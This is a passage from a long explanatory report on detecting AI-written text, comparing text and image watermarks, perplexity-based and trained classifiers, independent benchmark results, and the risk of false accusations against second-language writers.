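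An image detector does not have the original picture, just as a text detector does not have the model's probabilities, but the image detector loses much less as a result. Petrov and colleagues estimate the loss at about 10,000 bits out of several hundred thousand.

Their figures treat each kind of damage separately, so they don't cover a picture that someone crops, compresses and then deliberately attacks. They also rely on PSNR, which is a poor guide to what people notice. In *Pixel Seal*, Souček, Fernandez and colleagues attribute visible flaws in earlier watermarks partly to training with measures of this kind. The true capacity for an invisible signal is probably lower, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times lower to approach that of a short text.

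### The same error rate in both media

A text of 200 tokens with one bit of entropy per token can carry at most 200 bits of signal. If editing destroys 90% of the tokens, 20 bits remain, which is just enough for an error rate of one in a million.

Even this is too generous, because the detector cannot identify which tokens survived. Suppose each token is a choice between two equally likely options, and a marked text matches the key at all 200 tokens. Unmarked text matches at about 100 by chance. If someone replaces 90% of the marked tokens at random, the 20 survivors still match and so do about 90 of the replacements, for a total of about 110. Unmarked text has at least 110 matches about 9% of the time.

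In general, for n such choices, the share that must survive for the detector to catch half of the marked items at an FPR of one in a million is about

4.75 ÷ √n.

| Marked item | Two-way choices | Share that can be scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens at 0.26 bits each | 52 | 34% |
| 200 tokens at 1 bit each | 200 | 66% |
| Image with a 1,024-bit mark | 1,024 | 85% |
| 3,000 tokens at 1 bit each | 3,000 | 91% |
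| 512 by 512 image, 1 bit per channel value | 786,432 | 99.5% |

The 20-bit requirement and the 200-bit ceiling are bounds, and the ceiling applies to any text with that much entropy. The table is an illustration, because real choices are rarely between equally likely options and real damage is rarely random. Cropping, for example, moves every pixel it keeps, so a detector has to realign the image before it can read the signal. The last row is far beyond what any current system does. The 1,024-bit row is a fairer comparison with today's image watermarks, and its advantage over the 200-token text is much smaller than you would expect from the raw counts.

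### What copying and rewriting preserve

A text can keep its meaning even if every word is replaced, so a student can paraphrase an AI-generated essay to remove the evidence that AI wrote it and still have a usable essay. A picture's value lies mostly in how it looks, which depends on its pixels, so replacing them all with unrelated ones would produce a different picture.

This protection is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can change pixels invisibly just as a provider can, which is how regeneration works. But the attacker still has to keep the picture looking right, whereas someone paraphrasing a text can change all the wording a detector relies on and keep the meaning.

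Pasting a whole text preserves its watermark because every word stays the same. A screenshot may rescale and compress an image, but it keeps most of the image's appearance, including much of a robust watermark. Partial copying weakens a text's watermark more than an image's, since quoting one paragraph out of ten keeps only about a tenth of an already small number of bits.

Li and colleagues contrast text watermarks with a well-known image watermark, a hidden ring pattern that an examiner can see by reversing the generation process. In a watermarked text, each token is a plausible choice on its own, so the evidence exists only in the total across tokens. But they note that several image schemes also spread the mark over the whole picture, so the difference depends on the watermark's design as much as on the medium.

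### Roomy texts and cramped pictures

Long creative writing leaves plenty of room for a signal. As the table shows, a 3,000-token story with one bit per token could lose more of its signal than an image with a 1,024-bit mark and still be detectable. Code, short factual answers and passages that follow a fixed template leave little room, whichever watermark is used.

Faint noise that disappears in grass or hair can stand out on a plain white background, so logos, diagrams and other flat graphics hide less than photographs do. PSNR doesn't capture this difference, and by that measure solid grey is the best possible case for hiding a signal. Pictures of documents have the same plain backgrounds, and trace-based detectors struggle with them too. They also share the main weakness of text, because anyone who wants only the words in a generated letter or receipt can retype them without keeping the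 pixels.

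## How detectors recognise machine text by its statistics

Trace-based detectors work without a watermark. Some score how predictable a text is to a language model, while others are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Classifiers now do much better than predictability scoring on the output of current chatbots.

### Scoring a text with a language model

A language model picks likely tokens more consistently than a person does, so its writing should look unusually predictable to another language model. Perplexity measures this. The detector runs the text through a scoring model, notes the probability P that the model gave to each of the N tokens in turn, and calculates

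perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln P).

The exponent is the average surprisal in nats. The earlier figure of 2.56 nats per token for English text gives a perplexity of about 13, which means the scoring model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens at every step. The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

According to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), the original version of GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the perplexity varies through a text. People tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones, while a model's sentences are more evenly predictable. But perplexity is also low for any text the scoring model has memorised, so the Declaration of Independence looks machine-written. Perplexity also depends on the prompt, which the detector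 never sees, so a love letter in the style of a tax form will have high perplexity even if a model wrote it.

DetectGPT, from 2023, deals with this by comparing a text with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model blanks out some words and fills them in again, many times over, and the scoring model rates every version:

score = ln P(original) − average of ln P(altered versions).

DetectGPT scores a text by how much its probability under a model drops, on average, when the text is slightly altered, a measure called "probability curvature". A model's own text sits near a local peak of its probability, so almost any change makes it less likely and the score is clearly positive. Changes to a person's text raise the probability more often, so the score is closer to zero. With 100 altered versions, the number Emi and Spero used, the scoring model has to process 101 texts to judge one.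 Fast-DetectGPT, a successor that resamples individual tokens, needs less computation.

Binoculars uses two models to compute a ratio. The numerator is the first model's average surprisal at the tokens in the text. The denominator is the average surprisal that model would have had if the second model had chosen each token. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so its effect mostly cancels out. A low ratio means that the text is about as predictable as a model's choices would be.

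Perrone and Romano's tests showed that these scores can work well on open models writing from scratch. They do much worse on some commercial models. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested Binoculars at its strict setting on 30 articles from each of several models. It caught 29 by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 24 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 3 by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested detectors on 4,000 scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions. At an FPR of 1%, Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two open classifiers each missed more than two-thirds of each version's rewrites. Emi and Spero attribute poor detection to the method's reliance on probability estimates from models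 weaker than the one that wrote the text. They work for Pangram Labs, which sells a classifier, but these results are consistent with their explanation.

A recent version of this approach, *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), shuffles a text's sentences and measures how its perplexity changes. Before shuffling, perplexity varies less among machine texts than among human texts; afterwards, it varies more. The paper reports false positive rates up to 17 times lower than those of earlier methods. The detector needs no examples from the suspected model, but fitting it requires known human and machine texts in each genre.

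### Training a classifier on its own mistakes

A classifier learns the difference between machine and human text from examples, so nobody has to define that difference in advance. Choosing suitable examples is difficult. If the human texts are restaurant reviews and the machine texts are essays, the classifier will learn to tell reviews from essays instead of human text from machine text.

To train an early version of Pangram, Emi and Spero collected about 28 million documents written by people, all from 2021 or earlier. For some of these, they had language models write a "mirror", a machine text with the same topic and length. For a review, the prompt gave the name of the business, the star rating and the word count. They also removed obvious giveaways, such as an opening line that announces the essay to follow.

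Adding more random pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 texts per genre, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with 100,000. Most texts are easy, so a classifier that has seen a few thousand learns almost nothing from the next few thousand. Emi and Spero therefore went looking for difficult ones, a technique called hard-negative mining:

1. Train the classifier until it stops improving.
2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect those it wrongly flags.
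3. Take up to 10,000 of these false positives per genre and have a language model write a mirror for each.
4. Add the false positives and their mirrors to the training set, retrain, and repeat until another round no longer helps.

On documents kept out of training, the FPR fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and for Wikipedia articles from 5.34% to 0.05%. This process specifically trains the classifier on the kind of formulaic human essay that made a strict threshold useless in the earlier example, alongside machine texts on the same subjects, until it can separate them.

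These are the company's own figures, but outside tests also find very few false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a later version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from the study's control period.

The main drawback is that nobody can trace how the classifier reached a verdict, so a student who disputes a result has no reasoning to challenge. Pangram's founder has called it a black box, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Emi and Spero themselves advise against using it as the only evidence of cheating.

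### Why chat models leave traces

Training a pretrained model, called a base model, to be a chat assistant rewards answers that people prefer, whether or not they resemble human writing. This narrows the vocabulary, organisation and tone of the model's writing.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, measured the effect by comparing base models with the chat models built from them. They had both versions of each model continue the openings of human texts in five genres, from scientific abstracts to fiction, to about the original length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9% respectively.

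The researchers also measured the length of the word sequences that each continuation shared with a large collection of web text from before 2023. In every genre, the human continuations shared the longest sequences, followed by the base models' and then the chat models'. So later training seems to move models away from human writing, regardless of what a particular detector has learned to look for.

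These detectors therefore mostly recognise the style of chat assistants. They usually miss text from base models, perhaps partly because the classifiers were trained on little of it. The same narrowing leaves less room for a watermark.

*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) uses the difference between a base model and its chat version to estimate how strongly assistant training favours a given text. With a pair of small Llama models, the method averaged 91.77% on a standard set of detection tests, ahead of Binoculars.

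The traces differ between companies. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, the models tested were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. The researchers suggest that some developers may have trained their models on the output of other developers' models.

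### How well the detectors work on whole passages

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran one of the larger independent comparisons of detectors. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each generated a matching set. They then tested all the passages on three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and on RoBERTa, an open classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output.

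The table gives the lowest and highest error rates, which varied by genre and, for missed texts, by generating model.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed | AI passages under 50 words missed | AI passages missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–22% | 0–5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0–44% | 26–77% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | Not tested | 2–21% |
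| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 0–44% | 15–95% |

For whole passages, Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold separately for every genre, using the same texts they then tested it on, so the first two columns show a best case. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages because the threshold was in the wrong place, even though its AUROC on that model was above 0.98 in every genre.

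Nearly all of GPTZero's scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold hardly changed its results. It could flag either 0.7% of the human passages or none of them, and with the FPR capped at 0.5%, it caught no AI text. Under the same cap, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of any model's passages.

Passages under 50 words were harder for every commercial detector that could score them. The researchers excluded Originality.ai because it rejected some as too short. The 22% and 44% in the table come from news passages. The published rates imply only nine such passages per model, so Pangram's worst result is two missed texts. Some of the short AI passages may also have been too easy to detect. One example printed in the paper is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a requested joke.

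StealthGPT is a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to get past detectors. It often got text past GPTZero but hardly affected Pangram's results. It could also damage the writing. One news story in the paper came back with garbled sentences and a state employee who wasn't in the AI version. Pangram says its newest version catches 98.83% of text from 13 such tools (The Decoder, *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, 2026).

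### What happens when a model imitates an author

In all the tests so far, the models wrote more or less in their normal style. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested what happens when models imitate a particular author. It gathered 495 human passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 authors split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote something new in that author's style. Each model also wrote a second passage on the same topic from a basic prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 passages from basic prompts.

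| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| AI from a basic prompt, missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AI imitating an author, missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitated fiction, missed (of 99) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blogs, missed (of 99) | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific writing, missed (of 99) | 25% | 24% | 29% |

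Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction. Zero false alarms in 495 passages is impressive but still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%.

Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors, even though Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness and the other two as trained classifiers. Scientific conventions fix much of a paper's structure and tone, so a model probably has fewer chances to fall back on its usual style than in a short story. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, but that figure is rough because there were only 33 passages per model and genre.

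Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, because no passage was part human and part machine. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Either way, the detectors catch most imitations. But an imitation takes only five writing samples and one request, so a student with some old essays could easily make one.

### People and chatbots as detectors

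Some people detect AI-generated text about as well as the best software. Russell and colleagues hired freelancers to judge 300 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by models given the same titles and subtitles. Four of the freelancers rarely used chatbots for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they were confident in their judgments. Five others, who used chatbots for writing all the time, caught about 93% and wrongly flagged roughly 4%. The majority verdict of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or humanized.

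The five experienced readers had no training or feedback, but they knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic conclusions. One clue was that people repeat "says" when they quote somebody, while models use synonyms such as "notes" and "explains". The inexperienced readers mistakenly took unusual words as a sign of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a person.

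The panel's vote was much more reliable than the judgments of individual experts. One expert caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the humanized ones, and another wrongly flagged 9 of 30 human articles in one batch. At $2 per reader, a panel costs about $10 an article, which a literary prize could afford but a social network could not.

Chatbots used to be poor at detecting machine text, but they have improved quickly. In the same study, GPT-4o with a simple prompt caught 57% of o1-pro's articles and 7% of the humanized ones. Desai and colleagues later gave ten models a plain prompt and no tools, and tested them on 36,427 documents from 24 existing datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 human texts, while Pangram flagged none. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose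 rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. One of the study's co-authors works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

Unlike a classifier, a chatbot can give reasons for its verdict and quote passages as evidence, but its reasons can be bad. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date from before chatbots existed. When it used this argument on human texts that a model had rewritten, its accuracy fell from about 80% to 35%.

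### New models, short passages and unfamiliar material

A classifier learns only the styles in its training data, and companies keep releasing models with new ones. Nakajima and Mizuno tested this with their rewritten abstracts. Detectors trained on a model version's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions usually did nearly as well, but they caught just 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. These were the two models whose vocabulary had changed most from the previous version.

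Retraining on every version did not fully solve the problem. Running 23 detectors together, one for each version, caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A May 2026 version of Pangram missed most of them. Rewritten abstracts are harder to detect than text written from scratch, because the model keeps the content and some of the structure, so these figures are worse than a teacher would see with wholly generated essays.

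The same thing happens to commercial detectors between updates. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) independently found the same problem with abstracts by GPT-5.4, which Pangram recognised much better after the update. Epoch AI tested the updated version about a month later and found that it missed no plainly prompted text, so that result applies to a recently retrained detector.

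Length matters because each sentence adds a little evidence. Pangram (2026) set a minimum of 75 words for version 3.1, which rules out most social media posts. It divides longer documents into windows and judges each one, so a passage's surroundings can affect the result. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes a 5,000-word essay that Pangram judged entirely human with high confidence. Pangram judged a section of about 300 words from that essay, submitted on its own, to be entirely AI-written, also with high confidence. It judged smaller pieces of the section to be human again. deBoer says the essay was written without AI. If that's right, an accusation could depend on how much of a text the accuser pasted.

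Unfamiliar genres are less of a weakness than they used to be, at least for classifiers with very large training sets. Emi and Spero trained Pangram without any email and then tested it on emails from the energy company Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them and missed about 2% of AI-generated counterparts. After they added the other emails to its training, it made no errors on 1,000 they had held out. Languages other than English remain harder. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of non-English machine texts and an open detector caught 36%. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram's documentation also excludes AI translations and lists of references, and argues that users treat detection percentages as proof of where a text came from. The chance of a false accusation can also differ between groups of writers.

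### Texts with more than one author

Most test sets contain texts written entirely by people and texts written entirely by models, but most real use falls between the two. Pangram cites an OpenAI study which found that in two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask it to change text they supplied. Pangram therefore moved from a yes-or-no verdict to four labels: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and AI-generated.

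Adding more labels doesn't settle where to draw the lines between them. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including a set of texts in which the model typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. The two definitions classify so many texts differently that the researchers did not score Pangram on this category. The best chatbot, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly labelled 81% of these texts, compared with 96.5% of fully AI-generated texts. Some of its errors barely count as errors, because many people would call an essay human if a model had changed one word in fifty.

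Studies that count AI use have to choose a cutoff. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) treats a book as having "substantial" AI text if Pangram flags more than 25% of its windows, and "light" AI text if it flags fewer. Books at 24% and 26% are practically the same but fall into different groups. Counting mixed verdicts as AI use produces more false accusations. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, doing so made Pangram's false positive rate much higher on essays from before ChatGPT.

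Good detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares GPTZero with Pangram on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. Even with "mixed" verdicts counted as AI, GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human. It disagreed with Pangram on only 10 of the second group. Nobody knows how the journalists wrote the 108 articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

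Wording is also only part of authorship. A detector that examines prose should classify the work of Schnell's writer, who took only an outline from a model, as human, though a teacher might object more to the borrowed outline than to a paragraph a model had polished. Desai and colleagues tested whether chatbots could identify the source of a story's ideas separately from the source of its wording, using stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas correctly for 98% of the stories, and Gemini 4 Argon did so for 30%.

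## False accusations and writers whose first language is not English

A false positive rate is an average over many writers, so a detector can have a low rate overall and still wrongly flag one group often. Most research on this problem is about people who write in English as a second language. Detectors from 2023 often mistook their writing for AI-generated text. The best current detectors seem to make few errors on it, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

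### Seven detectors and 91 exam essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran two sets of essays through seven detectors available online in March 2023, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and ZeroGPT. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13. People wrote all the essays before ChatGPT existed.

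On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays (19.8%), and only two passed every detector. A teacher who checked a suspicious essay with a second tool would often have received the same wrong answer.

The tools all relied on perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to know fewer words and use more familiar sentence patterns, which makes their text easier for a language model to predict. Suppose a 100-token passage has a perplexity of 13, and its writer replaces 20 unusual tokens, each with a probability of 1%, with common ones that each have a probability of 10%. The average surprisal falls by 0.46 nats, which lowers the perplexity to about 8. A detector that flags everything below 10 would now flag the passage as machine-written. Liang and colleagues found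 that the 18 TOEFL essays every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

They also had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's and that of the American essays simpler.

| Essays | Average share flagged |
|---|---|
| TOEFL, original | 61% |
| TOEFL, vocabulary enriched | 12% |
| American, original | 5% |
| American, vocabulary simplified | 57% |

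Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, an article on Pangram's website, objects that the study still counted these rewritten essays as human. The objection is fair for the last row, where some of the flags may have been correct. But ChatGPT also rewrote the TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged far fewer of the rewritten versions than of the human originals. The detectors were therefore reacting mainly to vocabulary.

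### Objections to the study

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small. The gap of 56 percentage points is much too large to be chance, so the narrow range of writers is a bigger problem than the sample size. The essays are exam answers from a single forum, probably written mostly by Chinese speakers.

The two sets of essays differ in more than the writers' first language. TOEFL candidates are usually older than 13 and write under exam conditions, and a timed answer may be plainer than a school essay, whoever writes it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, criticises research of this kind for looking for unequal treatment only among characteristics of the writer, such as language status or dialect. Length could matter too. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that the detection company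 Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words. The vocabulary experiment partly answers these objections, because it compares each essay with a reworded version of itself.

For anyone choosing a detector today, the most serious limitation of these results is their age. Most of the seven detectors used GPT-2 as their scoring model, and the companies still in business have since replaced their products. The early error rates are still prominent, however. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review concerning medical students, gives a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones across six experiments. In later tests, error rates vary so much between detectors that such a median is a poor guide to any particular product.

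### What later tests found

Comparing pupils who do the same kind of schoolwork avoids much of the problem of comparing essays from different sources. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, with about a quarter of the essays written by English learners. Most detectors tended to flag learners' essays more often, even after the researchers controlled for length and perplexity, but only four showed an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter much.

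Those four were poor detectors. On a related set of essays, their AUROCs ranged from 0.26 to 0.81, and the one with the largest gap between groups was no better than guessing. The most accurate detector, Desklib, had an AUROC of 0.994, and its average scores for English learners and other pupils differed by only 0.001. Most detectors flagged non-White English learners more often than White ones but poorer pupils less often than richer ones, so they were not consistently biased against disadvantaged pupils. Human experts showed no significant bias, but they were right only about half the time.

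Correcting a non-native writer's English can raise or lower the risk of a false accusation, depending on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native writers had submitted between 2018 and 2022 to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. The researchers ran the detectors on each document before and after native-speaking editors corrected it. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from about 25% to 32% after editing, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from about 17% to 8%. One likely reason for the rise is that language models assign low probabilities to grammatical mistakes, so correcting them lowers perplexity.

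Before editing, the 13 false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores and applied the same threshold of 0.5, so the extreme rates may partly reflect a threshold that suited some detectors badly. They tested no commercial detectors and had no comparison group of native writers.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* provides the best independent evidence on commercial detectors. Among people who applied to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was released, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% and Pangram from 0.3%. The rates were no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English exams. However, applicants to this competitive programme probably wrote much better English than a typical learner. Their essays were also 250 to 500 words long, so the result does not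 cover short answers.

Vendors also report low false positive rates for weaker writers. Emi tested Pangram on 25,021 texts from four public collections of learner English, which the company had kept out of its training data. Pangram wrongly flagged eight texts, or 0.032%, and none of Liang and colleagues' 91 essays. Emi says the overall rate is not significantly higher than Pangram's general rate of 0.01%. But at 0.01%, two or three errors would be expected, and eight would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference is probably real, though an error rate of about 1 in 3,000 is still very low.

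| Test | Texts by second-language writers | Wrongly flagged | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91 TOEFL essays | 61% on average | Independent researchers |
| Park and colleagues | 104,752 documents sent for editing | 0–100%, by detector | University and editing company |
| *AI-written admissions essays* | Applications from before ChatGPT | No higher than for other applicants | Independent researchers |
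| Emi, on Pangram | 25,021 learner texts | 0.032% | Vendor |
| Emi, on GPTZero | The same 91 TOEFL essays | 1.1%, plus 6.6% "possible AI content" | Vendor |
| Emi, on Turnitin | Texts of 300 words or more | 1.4%, against 1.3% for native writers | Vendor |

The GPTZero and Turnitin figures come from the companies themselves. GPTZero's result is a large improvement on 2023, but the essays have been public since then, so a company could have adjusted its detector to them. The admissions study is the only test in the table that gives independent figures for a detector schools can buy now, and it does not cover Turnitin or younger and weaker writers.

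Researchers also disagree about whether better training can remove the bias. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained classifiers largely measure the same thing as perplexity-based scores, which is how typical a text's wording is. On this view, no design can remove the bias, because the detector needs the quantity that causes it. Emi instead credits Pangram's low rates to its training data, which includes non-native and informal English, many other languages and the human texts that earlier versions wrongly flagged. Emi also cites a 2024 study by ETS, which produces the GRE admissions test, that found no bias in simple detectors trained on essays that included non-native writing. The measured error rates favour Emi's explanation for ordinary chatbot text, but independent researchers need to repeat Pangram's test on learners.

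### When the writer used AI to improve the English

A detector with the same false positive rate for native and second-language writers can still flag second-language writers more often, because they have more reason to ask a chatbot for help with their English. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Most of those flags were probably correct, since the flag rate before ChatGPT was so low. The programme banned AI, but other institutions allow it for improving language, and readers cannot tell from a flag which kind of help a writer received.

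Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured how much AI editing affects detection. They took 306 abstracts published from 2013 to 2015 and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. The prompt asked for better, more human-sounding writing, which goes beyond correcting grammar, and the study did not test multilingual writers separately.

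Du and Koga (2025) discuss a similar experiment on human-written letters to a journal in their own letter, *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human, but flagged 75% to 85% as AI-generated after ChatGPT had polished them. They criticise the experiment for treating authors at American institutions as native English speakers, since many of those authors grew up elsewhere.

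The effect of chatbot editing has therefore more or less reversed. In 2023, asking ChatGPT for richer vocabulary would have protected many TOEFL candidates from a false accusation. Now a good classifier could detect the edits ChatGPT makes in response to the same request. GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human text that AI has rewritten, so an essay can be labeled correctly even though its writer is falsely accused of having a chatbot write it.

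### A population of varied writers

Differences in how people write limit detectors even if language models never improve, as Garland argues. A university marker usually does not know how a particular student normally writes, so a threshold that looks safe on average can be unsafe for the students whose prose is closest to a machine's. A false positive rate of 1% across 1,000 students could mean 10% for 100 of them and zero for the rest. If errors on different essays were independent, each of those 100 students would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag over ten essays.

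The argument uses the inequality TPR − FPR ≤ TV, which also holds for one student's writing at a time. Rearranged, it gives

student's FPR ≥ TPR − TV between that student's writing and AI text.

If a share π of students are within a distance δ of AI text, then averaging over everyone gives

average FPR ≥ π × (TPR − δ).

Garland gives an example in which the writing of 10% of students is within 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The false positive rate is at least 75% for those students and averages at least 7.5% across all students. If 10,000 students each submitted an honest essay, the detector would wrongly flag at least 750. If the university instead capped the rate at 1% for every student, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays. No detector that analyzes only one text can avoid this trade-off, however well it is trained.

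The mathematics is correct, but Garland made up the numbers for illustration and says nobody has measured them. Garland finds them plausible partly because of the 61.3% figure from 2023, which may only show that those detectors were bad.

The same inequality also limits how large the vulnerable group can be. Since π ≤ FPR ÷ (TPR − δ), few people can write like a machine if a detector makes few errors. Suppose Pangram has Emi's false positive rate of 0.032% on learners and catches 98% of chatbot essays on the same tasks. Then at most about 1 learner in 2,900 could be within 0.05 of a chatbot's normal prose. So if the company's figures are right, the trade-off is very mild in this case.

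It is harder to catch AI text without falsely accusing people when a model imitates a particular kind of writer, as the models did in Epoch AI's test. If a model imitated one student almost perfectly, a detector could catch the imitation only by also flagging that student's real work. Garland expects a similar problem with restrictive tasks, such as a 500-word summary of an assigned article, because they make everyone's answers more alike.

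Garland recommends that universities test a detector on confirmed human work before using it, measure the false positive rate separately by first language, degree, year and type of assignment, and publish that rate alongside the share of AI essays caught. This is practical and would quickly show whether the vendors' figures hold locally. Garland also suggests a different threshold for each group, which is more awkward. A university would have to judge students by different standards according to their first language, and a stricter threshold would miss more cheating in the groups it applied to. The alternative is to collect evidence beyond the one text, such as drafts, earlier essays or a conversation about the work.

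Watermarks avoid the problem in principle. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a watermark's false positive rate does not depend on the kind of text a person writes. A student with a simple vocabulary therefore runs no extra risk of being flagged, unless a chatbot has polished or translated the essay.

Second-language writers may not be the only group that detectors wrongly flag more often. Chambers and Kelley compared about 60,000 posts from autism forums and general forums on Reddit, using OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. With all posts cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. Low perplexity doesn't explain the gap, because posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average. Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic, and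 some of the newer posts may have been AI-written. *BAID* (2025) extends tests for bias to other characteristics, including age, dialect and political leaning.

### What happens to the people accused

Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino ones. These are self-reports, and they do not show how often a detector was responsible.

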